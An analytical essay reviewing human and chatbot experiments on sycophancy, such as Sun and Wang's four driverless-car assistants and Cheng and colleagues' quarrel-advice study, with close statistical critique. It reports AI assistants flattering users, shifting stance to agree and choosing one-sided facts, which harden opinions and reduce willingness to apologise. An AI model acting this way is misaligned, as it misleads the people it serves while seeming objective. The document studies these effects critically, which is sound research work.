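People who miss flattery only because they are busy should grow suspicious once they have time to think, but people who want to believe it may use that time to think of reasons why it is true. Park and colleagues cite research in which people searched their memories for past successes that confirmed a flattering message. They also argue that a compliment becomes more believable when several colleagues repeat it, and that chief executives scrutinise praise less when it comes from other leaders, whom they regard as experts.

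If agreement is a form of flattery, Vonk's explanation should cover it too, and may even fit it better than praise. Someone who receives a compliment can wonder whether they deserve it, but people already think their own opinions are correct, so they have an innocent explanation when somebody else agrees.

People who notice ingratiation don't necessarily think less of the ingratiator, either. *The Curvilinear Effect of Newcomer Ingratiation on Leader-Member Exchange*, a paper about new employees and their supervisors, proposes that supervisors may take the behaviour at face value. When they do, the more a newcomer ingratiates, the more they attribute the behaviour to a favourable motive, the wish to build a good relationship.

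### Measuring detection

Of these studies, Hamilton's thesis at Michigan State University comes closest to directly comparing how easily people detect praise and agreement. Hamilton wrote that Jones and others had firmly asserted that conformity was harder to detect, but that there was little conclusive evidence that any tactic was better or worse than another.

To get realistic material, Hamilton offered male students extra credit if they could make an experimenter like them. An assistant told each student to try flattery, conformity and self-promotion in turn, and Hamilton recorded the conversations. One student began by complimenting the experimenter's appearance. When the same student had to conform, he agreed with one complaint after another about the course videotapes. In a pilot study, 79 other students read transcripts and sorted each conversation into one of ten categories, three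 of which represented the ingratiation tactics.

The tactic made almost no difference to how many of the 79 judges put a conversation in an ingratiating category. Two students' conversations went on to the main experiment. For one student, the number was between 66 and 69, whether he was flattering, conforming or promoting himself. For the other, it was 53 or 54.

This is weak evidence against the idea that people always miss conformity. As Hamilton acknowledged, the sycophancy in the conversations was obvious, and the conformists reversed opinions they had just expressed. The judges were also observers, who tend to be more suspicious than the person being agreed with. A judge who chose the category for conformity may have noticed only that the student kept agreeing, without concluding that he was trying to be liked.

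In the main experiment, 350 students each read one conversation and rated how coherent it was, meaning how organised, logical and effective it seemed. Conformity scored higher than flattery, but self-promotion unexpectedly scored higher than both. Readers who first learned that the student was unscrupulous, was close to failing and had a teacher who played favourites rated the conversations as slightly more coherent than did readers who had learned the opposite. A conversation can make more sense because the reader knows what the student is after, so these scores are a poor measure of concealment.

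The research on people therefore gives stronger evidence that bosses like agreement than that they fail to detect it. Gordon's meta-analysis took account of how transparent ingratiation seemed, and Hamilton's judges classified conversations directly, but the boardroom studies mostly inferred targets' suspicions from their later behaviour. Praise and agreement were also hard to separate. Chief executives got both from the same colleagues, and even when Hamilton's students were supposed to use only flattery, readers found them nearly as agreeable as flattering.

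A fair test would give some people only praise and others only agreement, then ask them, as separate questions, whether they noticed it and why they thought the speaker did it. This is difficult with human speakers, who unintentionally mix warmth and agreement, but researchers can give a chatbot separate instructions for its tone and its opinions.

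## An experiment that varied praise and agreement separately

Sun and Wang varied praise and agreement separately in the experiment behind the driverless-car exchange, which they presented in 2026 at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. They built four assistants on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave them the same articles about driverless cars. Two adapted their stance to the user and two stayed balanced. In each pair, one was complimentary and the other neutral. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a paper on measuring praise in language models, notes that a model can agree without praising, praise without agreeing, or do both. Three of Sun and Wang's assistants matched these cases, and the fourth did neither.

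### The four assistants

The researchers chose driverless cars after asking 101 people about four possible topics. Opinion on the cars was almost evenly divided, with 45% positive and 40% negative, while the other topics each had a clear majority on one side. The adapting assistants would therefore move towards enthusiasm about as often as towards doubt, so the results could not simply reflect a liking for cheerful or gloomy assistants.

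Every assistant was told to open with a balanced overview and then ask for the user's opinion and reasons. The adapting assistants moved towards that opinion as the conversation went on, while the balanced ones had to acknowledge it but always present both sides. The complimentary assistants were told to use warm, friendly and enthusiastic language. The neutral, balanced assistant was told to use "clear, precise, authoritative, and well-structured" language and to avoid hedging, apologies, "please" and "thank you".

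In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user who distrusts driverless cars says that carmakers should just make ordinary cars safer. The complimentary adapting assistant calls this "such a brilliant perspective" and adds that research supports it. In another, an enthusiast tells the neutral adapting assistant how much safer the roads will be without human error. It replies, "Available data supports your observation," and lists several encouraging test results and no discouraging ones. The neutral assistant thus agreed openly, but without praise and in the style of a technical report.

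The balanced assistants could be argumentative. When another enthusiast called the technology's potential incredible, the neutral one answered by pointing to incomplete regulations, job losses and high costs. The complimentary one told a doubtful user they had made an excellent point about reliability, then explained that most accidents involve human error.

Sun and Wang recruited 250 American adults through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded 26 who entered the wrong completion code or failed an attention check, which left 224, or about 56 for each assistant. Participants rated their attitude to driverless cars, talked with an assistant chosen at random, and answered a questionnaire. All of this took 5.8 minutes on average, so the conversations must have been short.

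The most important measure was perceived authenticity. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the assistant's responses "felt artificial", that its messages "seemed insincere", and that it was "pretending something just to please its users". The researchers reversed the scores, so a high score means the assistant seemed genuine.

### How genuine the assistants seemed

| Assistant | Perceived authenticity | Users who kept or strengthened their opinion | Average change |
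|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary, adapting | 3.55 | 67.9% | 0.34 |
| Complimentary, balanced | 4.03 | 60.4% | 0.45 |
| Neutral, adapting | 4.09 | 72.9% | 0.40 |
| Neutral, balanced | 3.71 | 57.1% | 0.45 |

Adapting to the user made the complimentary assistant seem less genuine and the neutral one more genuine. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of adaptation depended on tone. If tone made no difference to how people react to adaptation, an interaction at least this large would turn up by chance about 3 times in 100 (p = .033). Averaged over both tones, adaptation had no detectable effect on how genuine the assistant seemed (p = .81), so researchers who compared adapting with balanced assistants and ignored tone would have concluded that users don't mind either way.

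Comparing the two adapting assistants comes closest to testing quiet agreement, because both moved towards the user's view but only one paid compliments. The neutral one scored 0.54 points higher, the largest gap between any two of the four assistants. It seemed about as genuine as the assistant that paid compliments but kept its position.

These differences are still modest. All four averages are within half a point of 4, the middle of the scale, so participants as a group found none of the assistants clearly genuine or clearly fake. The interaction has a partial eta squared of .02, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in authenticity ratings that the other factors leave unexplained.

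### What the ratings say about noticing

A high authenticity score does not necessarily mean that users failed to notice an assistant trying to please them. Only the third statement, about pretending in order to please, comes close to measuring whether they noticed. The other two can pick up different complaints. Someone who talked to the neutral, balanced assistant might call it artificial because it sounded like a manual, without suspecting it of anything. Sun and Wang averaged the three answers, and the averages do not show which statement produced the interaction, so results for the third statement alone would be more informative.

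Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with questions of this kind. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, they asked people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on a long list of statements. They dropped the statements about sincerity and naturalness from their scale because the answers related too inconsistently to the other answers.

When participants were asked directly about adaptation, the adapting assistants scored higher (4.58) than the balanced ones (4.01), which counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and it was larger in a pretest with 98 people (4.03 against 3.21).

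The balanced assistants may have scored surprisingly high because they were instructed to acknowledge the user's opinion. One woman wrote that her complimentary, balanced assistant "validated my side" while also offering other viewpoints. Users who mistake acknowledgement for agreement will tend to say that the assistant adjusted to them, even if its position never changed.

Every conversation in the experiment also began with a balanced statement, which gave users some help in noticing the assistant's agreement. In the samples, though, this statement is a single sentence about great potential and significant challenges, which is easy to forget.

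Sun told the University of Florida that influence through neutral-toned adaptation is "much harder to detect". Testing this would require the adaptation ratings for each of the four assistants, because the averages in the paper fit either of two patterns. If users of the complimentary pair saw a full point of difference between the adapting and balanced assistants, and users of the neutral pair saw almost none, the strong form would be right about quiet agreement. If both pairs showed the same gap, users would have noticed the quiet shift just as well but judged it more kindly.

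### Irritation and trust

Psychological reactance is the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. Sun and Wang measured it by asking participants how angry or annoyed they felt and whether they had looked for flaws in the responses. Users of the balanced assistants, which kept giving both sides, reported more reactance (an average of 2.75) than users of the adapting ones (2.09, p = .004), though neither group was very annoyed on average. The effect (partial eta squared = .04) was about twice as large as the interaction on authenticity.

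The results on trust are harder to interpret. Sun and Wang measured cognitive trust (believing the assistant is competent and reliable), affective trust (feeling that it cares), and whether people intended to keep using the assistant. They do not give the average trust in each assistant, but report indirect effects instead. To calculate these, they estimated how much an assistant's behaviour changed a feeling such as reactance and how strongly that feeling was associated with trust, then multiplied the two estimates.

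Adaptation lowered reactance, which raised cognitive trust by about a quarter of a point and intention to use the assistant by 0.15 points, but had no effect on affective trust. Adaptation's effect through authenticity depended on tone. Compliments added 0.16 points less to cognitive trust when the assistant adapted than when it stayed balanced, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.37, which only just excludes zero.

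For the complimentary adapting assistant, the two routes work in opposite directions, because users found it less irritating but also less genuine. Without the averages, nobody can tell which of the four assistants people trusted most. Participants also rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, and someone who liked the assistant would tend to rate it highly on both, so the calculation cannot establish that one led to the other. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarises the experiment as "finding that agreement without flattery increases trust", but the results are less clear-cut.

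### Giving oneself the credit

At the end, participants wrote down their thoughts. Among those who had talked to the complimentary adapting assistant, 26 expressed scepticism, which is nearly half the group if the four groups were about equal. A 24-year-old man found it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man whom people stop taking seriously. A 34-year-old woman wrote that it had agreed with everything she said but had added little to support or counter her arguments. Ten participants complained, as she did, of thin content.

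Two men who had talked to the neutral adapting assistant reacted differently. One, aged 26, wrote that the bot had seemed to agree with him, but he didn't think this was because of its programming. "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars," he explained. His comment illustrates the weak form of the hypothesis, because he noticed the agreement and considered the correct explanation, but rejected it for a more flattering one.

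The other man, who was 22, had no objection to an AI changing its position if the user's arguments were "credible and valid". The principle is reasonable, but his assistant had instructions to adapt its position no matter what he argued. To discover this, he would have had to start again and argue the other side with arguments of the same quality.

People usually have some reason for what they believe, so a user who asks why the assistant agreed can answer without assuming a hidden motive. Compliments are perhaps easier to doubt for the same reason. If the assistant calls a remark about blind spots brilliant, the praise sounds exaggerated to a user who knows the remark was only sensible, whereas agreement would sound deserved.

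The comments illustrate reactions but cannot show how common each one was. Sun and Wang say the comments reflect themes and not systematic differences between the groups, and they don't report how many users of the neutral adapting assistant were sceptical. Only six participants in total said they appreciated the assistant's alignment with their views. The questionnaire may also have prompted some of the scepticism, because it included statements about the assistant adjusting its opinions and pretending in order to please. Participants who read these before commenting had more reason to think about motives than people do in ordinary use.

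One comment suggests that the assistants did not always follow their instructions, or that users did not always notice when they did. A 69-year-old man, whose assistant was complimentary and supposed to adapt, was pleased that it made valid points which "pleasantly countered" his own. In the sample conversation with that assistant, it also mentions promising safety records in an early reply to a sceptic, then gives up the defence in later replies. Such lapses would make the adapting and balanced assistants more alike and the measured differences smaller.

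### How firm the numbers are

Sun and Wang planned for an effect of f = .25, where f compares the spread of the group averages with the spread among people within a group. They calculated that 128 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size, and they recruited more. But the interaction they found had an f of only about .14. A study needs close to 400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. With 224, it would detect the effect a little more than half the time.

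This also gives some reason to expect that the true effect is smaller still. When a study has only an even chance of detecting an effect, the results that reach significance tend to be those exaggerated by luck.

The evidence that tone changes how people react to adaptation is stronger than the evidence for either specific claim, that adaptation hurts a complimentary assistant or that it helps a neutral one. The paper describes the complimentary assistant as significantly more authentic when it stayed balanced, but the standard errors reported with the averages imply a p-value of roughly .09 for that difference. For the neutral pair, where adaptation seemed to help, the p-value is about .19. The difference between the two adapting assistants comes closest to the usual .05 threshold, at about .06.

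The authenticity figures, at least, are mostly consistent. The printed averages and errors imply an F value (a test statistic that is larger when chance is a less likely explanation) of about 4.5 for the interaction, and the paper reports 4.58. However, the paper gives the average authenticity for the whole sample as 4.25, which is higher than the average for any of the four groups. That figure may have been calculated before the researchers reversed the scores.

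The reported figures are less consistent for the checks on whether participants perceived the intended differences. For adaptation, the printed averages and errors imply an F of nearly 10, but the paper reports 4.53. For manner, participants rated the complimentary assistants at 4.97 and the neutral ones at 4.81, which implies an F of about 1, but the paper reports 9.18. Swapping the two reported F values would fix the mismatch for adaptation but not the one for manner. An F of 9.18 would require a gap of nearly half a point, so one of the two averages for manner may be a misprint.

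If they are correct, participants saw almost no difference in manner between an assistant that gushed and one that was forbidden to say "thank you", which makes it difficult to attribute any effect to the compliments. Such a small difference seems unlikely, because the gap in manner was 0.7 points in the pretest, and users in the main experiment felt more human contact with the complimentary assistants (4.10 against 3.56). The scale may be partly at fault. Participants rated whether the assistant seemed warm, personal, careful and willing to listen, among other things, but none of the scale's words referred to praise, and a dry assistant can also be careful and attentive.

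### Opinions barely moved

Participants rated driverless cars before and after the conversation, on scales such as harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise. On average their attitudes did not change, and neither the assistant's stance nor its manner made a detectable difference. The great majority moved by one point or not at all. This is not surprising after a few minutes' talk about a familiar subject. An assistant that agrees with everyone also would not be expected to change people's minds, though it might harden their views.

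To look for hardening, Sun and Wang counted participants who started on one side and afterwards held the same position as strongly or more strongly. The rate was highest with the neutral adapting assistant, at 72.9%, and lowest with the neutral balanced one, at 57.1%. The paper's text instead gives 67.9% for the neutral adapting assistant, but its table lists that figure for the complimentary adapting assistant.

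Even with the correct number, this is weak evidence that quiet agreement reinforces opinions. The count combines people whose opinions didn't change with people whose opinions became more extreme. With about fifty people in each group, chance would produce a gap of 16 points roughly one time in ten. And the average change listed beside these rates was larger for the balanced assistants (0.45) than for the neutral adapting one (0.40). Sun and Wang urge caution about how much these figures mean in practice.

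### A threshold of suspicion, or the authority of a formal voice

Sun and Wang explain the interaction with a threshold account. On this account, users give little thought to a compliment or a concession alone, but repeated pairings of the two exceed what they expect from ordinary politeness. Users then see the agreement, which had looked like an honest response, as part of an effort to please.

This fits the comments about yes-men and what Rehani and colleagues found about how readers judge a chatbot. Readers who saw a motive in the chatbot, rating it as eager to please and trying to get into the user's good graces, also tended to rate it as excessively flattering. Ratings of how far it supported the user's viewpoint and left assumptions unquestioned formed a separate cluster. However, these readers were observing someone else's conversation, and the most sycophantic chatbots they read had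 instructions to both flatter and agree.

The threshold account doesn't fully explain the score of the fourth assistant, which was neutral and balanced. If suspicion arises only when the cues occur together, the complimentary, adapting assistant should seem less genuine than the other three, which should score about the same. But the neutral, balanced assistant scored 3.71, much closer to the complimentary, adapting assistant's 3.55 than to the other two scores. Something else must have lowered its score. Perhaps a list of objections in a cold voice sounds like a machine reciting a script, and a few kind words make the same objections sound like a response. That is plausible, but it isn't part of the threshold account.

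Two levels of praise and two of adaptation also can't reveal a threshold, because many kinds of interaction would produce the same four averages. To find one, a researcher would have to increase the compliments in small steps and see whether suspicion rises slowly or jumps.

A rival explanation is that the neutral assistant's formal style made its agreement credible, and that the absence of compliments mattered much less than it seems to. Sun and Wang acknowledge as a limitation that they may have confused neutrality with formality. Their prompt for the neutral tone demanded precision and authority, and people may associate that style with experts who have no interest in being liked. "Available data supports your observation" would then sound like the conclusion of someone who had checked.

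The simplest version of the rival explanation, that people take formality itself as a sign of sincerity, fails because the neutral, balanced assistant was just as formal and people did not find it especially genuine. The explanation is more plausible if formality adds weight specifically to agreement. Users may welcome an expert's confirmation and accept it as real, but find it mechanical when an expert keeps refusing to take sides.

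The two explanations make different predictions about two assistants that Sun and Wang did not build. The first would compliment users formally ("This is a well-constructed argument") while it adapted. Users should distrust it if praise triggers suspicion, but not if a formal voice keeps them from suspecting agreement. The second would adapt in casual language without praise ("Yeah, sensors do fail a lot in the rain"). The threshold account predicts that people would accept this as readily as they accepted the technical version.

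The complimentary prompt also specified enthusiasm, which complicates the result. The sample replies are full of exclamation marks and phrases like "Oh wow". Rehani and colleagues found that readers' ratings of a chatbot's excitement were associated with favourable perceptions of it, while their ratings of its flattery and eagerness to please were associated with unfavourable ones. If that holds here, the enthusiasm may have partly offset the effect of the flattery, and an assistant that praised its users more calmly could have aroused more suspicion. Sun and Wang also note that the styles they tested may be more pronounced than those of ordinary assistants. A commercial assistant that adds one mild compliment to its agreement might stay below the threshold for arousing suspicion, if there is one.

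### The nearest thing to a replication

No published study appears to have repeated the full design with human participants. The closest attempt is a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When AI Flatters Too Much* (Hu, 2026). Hu reused Sun and Wang's prompts on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it talk with 128 simulated users aged 18 to 25, who were also played by a Llama model.

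Hu built only two of the four assistants, the complimentary adapting one and the neutral balanced one. These differ in both manner and stance, so comparing them can't test the interaction. Sun and Wang's human participants also saw little difference between these two, at 3.55 against 3.71 for authenticity. Hu's simulated users rated the complimentary adapting assistant slightly higher for trustworthiness, 6.02 against 5.80, but not reliably higher for trust itself.

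The most useful part of the thesis is its check on what the simulated users perceived. They found the complimentary adapting assistant more validating than the other, but did not reliably rate it as more agreeable or less balanced. Hu suggests that the model may have given fairly balanced answers in flattering language. The same instructions can evidently produce different mixtures of praise and accommodation on different models, so anyone who repeats the experiment needs to measure what the assistants actually said and not rely on the prompts alone. The simulated users provide little evidence about whether people notice when a language model is being agreeable, because they were language models themselves.

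Larger experiments with people have varied sycophancy without separating agreement from flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 participants make economic decisions, some with help from an ordinary chatbot and some with help from one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. That would fit a threshold, but the instructions raised both agreement and flattery in all 30 tasks, so either could have put people off. Tone also seems to affect some outcomes more than others. In a study of advice on personal conflicts, according to The Decoder, a warm or machine-like style made no significant difference to how much people blamed themselves, but moderately influenced their moral trust in the model.

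## Why an agreeing chatbot is rated as objective

Users who think an assistant is on their side, as a loyal friend would be, may discount its agreement a little, even if they find the assistant genuine. Users who think it is unbiased don't have that reason to discount its agreement. Two groups of researchers have asked people how biased or objective a chatbot seemed after it agreed or disagreed with them, about politics in one group's work and personal quarrels in the other's.

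### Conversations about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the methods. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Participants rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation. The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, did the same for abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

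*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that agreeing chatbots raised the extremity of people's opinions by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, while disagreeing chatbots lowered extremity by 2.28. These shifts are small, but they followed a single brief conversation.

Participants viewed the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. They were right about the disagreeing chatbots, which were instructed to challenge participants whatever they believed, but wrong about the agreeing ones, whose instructions were equally one-sided.

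Some of that gap may arise because users resent a chatbot that challenges them, rather than because they fail to notice when one flatters them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing an agreeing AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, since affirmation and challenge may each have separate effects.

Ordinary assistants may also do less harm than specially instructed ones. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, GPT-4o without instructions did not make opinions on gun control significantly more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatbot advice made people's decisions less polarised on average, although a more sycophantic version reduced this effect.

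In their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of supplying facts from those of validation. Some chatbots agreed or disagreed with the participant and supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or contradicted the participant. Among the chatbots that supplied facts, the agreeing ones left people with more extreme opinions than the disagreeing ones did. Iyer reports no such difference among the chatbots that supplied no facts. Validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

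So the part of sycophancy that users enjoyed was not the part that changed their opinions. An assistant that drops the compliments can still sway users through a one-sided choice of facts. This is hard to notice, because if each fact is true, a user who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* found a similar but less clear division. The information participants got either favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, where voters list candidates in order of preference, and its tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the tone had a smaller, separate effect. Few people know much about ranked-choice voting, though, so this is evidence about slanted information in general more than about information slanted towards users' existing views.

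### Advice about quarrels

In two of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from the Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten version that agreed with the forum users.

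In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict |
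|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences on seven-point scales between people with a supportive adviser and people with a disapproving one. The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, as one would expect, since people know more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% of people with a disapproving adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of people with a supportive one.

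People also preferred the supportive adviser. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted its competence and integrity somewhat more. In the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments had no neutral adviser. This matters most in the live chat, where the researchers had looked for conflicts with reasonable arguments on both sides. A chatbot that calls the user's behaviour unjustified in every such case is also biased, and some of the difference may come from people it persuaded to apologise when they had done little wrong.

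According to Fortune (2026), participants rated supportive and disapproving replies as about equally objective. A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues also measured how often people mentioned objectivity unprompted. After reading or chatting, participants wrote a few sentences about the AI, and GPT-4o labelled whether each text described the AI as unbiased, objective or similar. Such descriptions appeared in 7% of the texts about supportive AIs and 8% of those about disapproving AIs, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .18). Cheng, Lee and colleagues call this analysis limited, because people can think an adviser is objective without writing it down.

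Participants could hardly have missed which side the adviser took, because the sycophantic reply told them they were in the right, the objective reply told them they were in the wrong, and their own verdicts moved accordingly. They apparently did not count its support as a sign of bias, which is what the weak form of the hypothesis predicts. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) therefore goes further than the numbers allow when it concludes that participants "couldn't tell the difference" between sycophantic and objective responses.

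In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, an adviser's support had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective. The coefficients for this extra effect were 0.72 on feeling right and −0.52 on willingness to repair, compared with overall effects of 1.55 and −1.04. However, participants judged the adviser's objectivity after reading its advice, so they may have called it objective because it had convinced them.

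Participants who thought from its label that a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a person had written the same words, but it swayed them just as much. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford's news service that users don't realise sycophancy makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". On this view, a user can recognise that an assistant is sycophantic and still underestimate its effect on them.

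Much of the supportive chatbot's agreement was also hard to see because it lay in what the chatbot left out. It raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the disapproving chatbot did. Someone still angry with a flatmate is unlikely to notice that the flatmate's side is missing.

### Taking away the warmth

In the experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues tested whether a friendly tone makes sycophantic advice persuasive. If it did, developers could fix the problem by making assistants sound more like machines. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend without changing the content, adding phrases such as "I'm here for you". Half the participants read the warm version, and the other half read the plainer original.

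Removing the warmth from the adviser's style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the quarrel, and it did not change how the adviser's support affected either.

Style did affect moral trust, or belief in the adviser's integrity. Support raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply was machine-like, but the estimates imply almost no increase when it was warm. This resembles Sun and Wang's finding that friendliness and accommodation together made a driverless car's assistant seem less genuine. The moral trust result is fragile because its confidence interval reaches zero. The 2025 preprint also gives a slightly different figure for this result, and reports the published article's figure as the one for people's intention to return.

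Neither style was strictly quiet agreement, because in both the model openly told the user they were not in the wrong. Plain language can also carry a compliment. Schneier on Security quotes a model's answer to a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed: "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The answer has no exclamation marks or words like "brilliant", and it sounds like a counsellor's assessment, but it credits the user with a good motive for a long deception based only on the user's account. The experiment shows that a cooler tone doesn't protect people, but not how much of the effect would remain if the model also left out every favourable remark about the user's character.

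### Why agreement looks like objectivity

Psychologists described people's tendency to see agreement as objectivity long before chatbots. In their 1996 essay *Naive Realism in Everyday Life*, Lee Ross and Andrew Ward argued that people believe they see the world as it is, undistorted by their own position. A naive realist therefore expects other reasonable people with the same facts to agree, and concludes that anyone who disagrees is ill-informed, irrational or biased. Agreement seems to need no explanation, because the other person appears simply to have looked at the facts.

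On this account, Rathje's participants rated the chatbot as unbiased because they thought it described gun control correctly, not to reward it for taking their side. The participant in Sun and Wang's experiment who attributed his assistant's agreement to his own good points reasoned in much the same way.

People also check welcome conclusions less carefully than unwelcome ones. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) by having students test their own saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency. The test strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Some students believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got bad news took longer to accept the result, and more of them repeated the test.

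Lighter scrutiny would let an assistant's one-sided facts go unchallenged because users wouldn't look for what is missing. Naive realism affects how users judge the speaker, so it can make an assistant seem unbiased even to someone who has read every line carefully. The two probably reinforce each other, but they would need different remedies, since a user who merely hadn't looked closely might see the slant if given a reason to look.

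People tend to see a source that doesn't take their side as biased against them, which is called the hostile media effect. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper named it in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), after showing 144 students the same American television reports on the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Each group expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against its side. Students who knew more about the events saw more bias. Later studies used coverage that did favour one side, and found that people on that side saw less bias in it than their opponents did.

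If people react to assistants the same way, a developer who makes an assistant more balanced on a heated subject could face more accusations of bias from both sides. Sun and Wang's balanced assistants did annoy people more than the adapting ones. But Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies to people's quarrels as implicit support.

Both reactions are possible because people can interpret a neutral reply in different ways. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel half expects criticism, and may take its absence as approval. The pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students expected the reports to confirm what they firmly believed, so anything less looked like opposition. The hostile media effect would then be strongest among committed partisans, and might hardly arise when a user has only a mild opinion about driverless cars.

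Users may see a chatbot as objective because it is a machine. Researchers call the assumption that machines are more objective than people the "machine heuristic." In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, slanted information had more effect on people who held this assumption but, surprisingly, less effect on people who already trusted AI.

### What an agreeing answer is worth

People can make this mistake without being vain or prejudiced. A careful person who thinks an assistant is independent should become more confident when it agrees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the size of the increase.

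Suppose a user is 60% sure that a claim is true, which is odds of 3 to 2. The user consults an assistant that they take to be right 80% of the time, independently of what they said. If the claim is true, such an assistant agrees 80% of the time, and if it is false, 20% of the time. The revised belief is

P(true | assistant agrees) = (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 86%

If another assistant of the same quality also agrees, the user should be 96% sure.

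Now suppose the assistant agrees with everyone, so it agrees 100% of the time whether the claim is true or false. Its agreement then carries no information, and the user should stay at 60%. The user did the arithmetic correctly, and the extra 26 percentage points come entirely from their mistaken idea of how the assistant produced its answer.

Real assistants lie somewhere in between. One that gives its honest opinion half the time and agrees automatically the other half will agree with 90% of users' true claims and 60% of their false ones. Its agreement should raise a user's confidence in a claim from 60% to about 69%. Its disagreement is much more informative and should lower that confidence from 60% to about 27%. A fully independent adviser's disagreement should have the same effect, because the assistant disagrees only when it is giving its honest opinion.

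Users of a mildly sycophantic assistant should therefore discount its agreement and take its objections seriously. Rathje's participants tended to do the reverse, calling disagreeing chatbots biased and agreeing ones unbiased. Those objections were worthless too, because the chatbots were instructed to object, but people who judge an ordinary assistant the same way will ignore the answers that could help them most.

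Bayes' rule can partly explain why people think well of those who agree with them. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro made this argument about newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). A user might be 90% sure of something and not know whether an adviser is an expert, who is right 80% of the time, or is just guessing. If both seem equally likely at first, agreement should raise the chance that the adviser is an expert from 50% to 60%, and disagreement should lower it to 34%, because experts agree more often than guessers with people who are usually right. The user goes wrong only by being too sure of their own opinion or by overlooking the possibility that the adviser always agrees.

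### Sycophancy as biased sampling

An assistant usually gives the user examples and facts as well as a verdict. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat sycophancy as a sampling problem, in which the assistant chooses evidence that fits the user's idea instead of evidence typical of the world.

In their model, a user starts with several hypotheses and some belief in each. After examples d₁ to dₙ, belief in any hypothesis h is proportional to

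p(h) × p(d₁ | h) × p(d₂ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h)

where p(h) is the starting belief and each further term is the probability of that example if h were true. When the examples come from the real process, the product gradually favours whichever hypothesis describes that process best, and the user approaches the truth. A sycophantic assistant instead generates examples from the hypothesis the user has just stated, h*. The same calculation then favours h*, whatever the truth is. The user needs no bias at all to go wrong, only the belief that the examples are a fair sample.

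Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such users learns nothing on average. Suppose 100 people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and must guess the rule behind them. Each thinks it 60% likely that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and 40% likely that it is "any even numbers". If people propose rules in proportion to their beliefs, 60 will propose the narrow rule and 40 the broad one. The assistant shows each group examples that fit its proposal, until everyone is nearly certain that their own proposal is right. Average belief in the narrow rule is still 60%, but now 60 people are convinced of it and the other 40 are convinced of the broad rule.

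The proof depends on people stating hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If everyone instead stated the rule they thought most likely, the assistant would convince all 100 people of the narrow rule. If that rule were false, the group would end up further from the truth than when it started.

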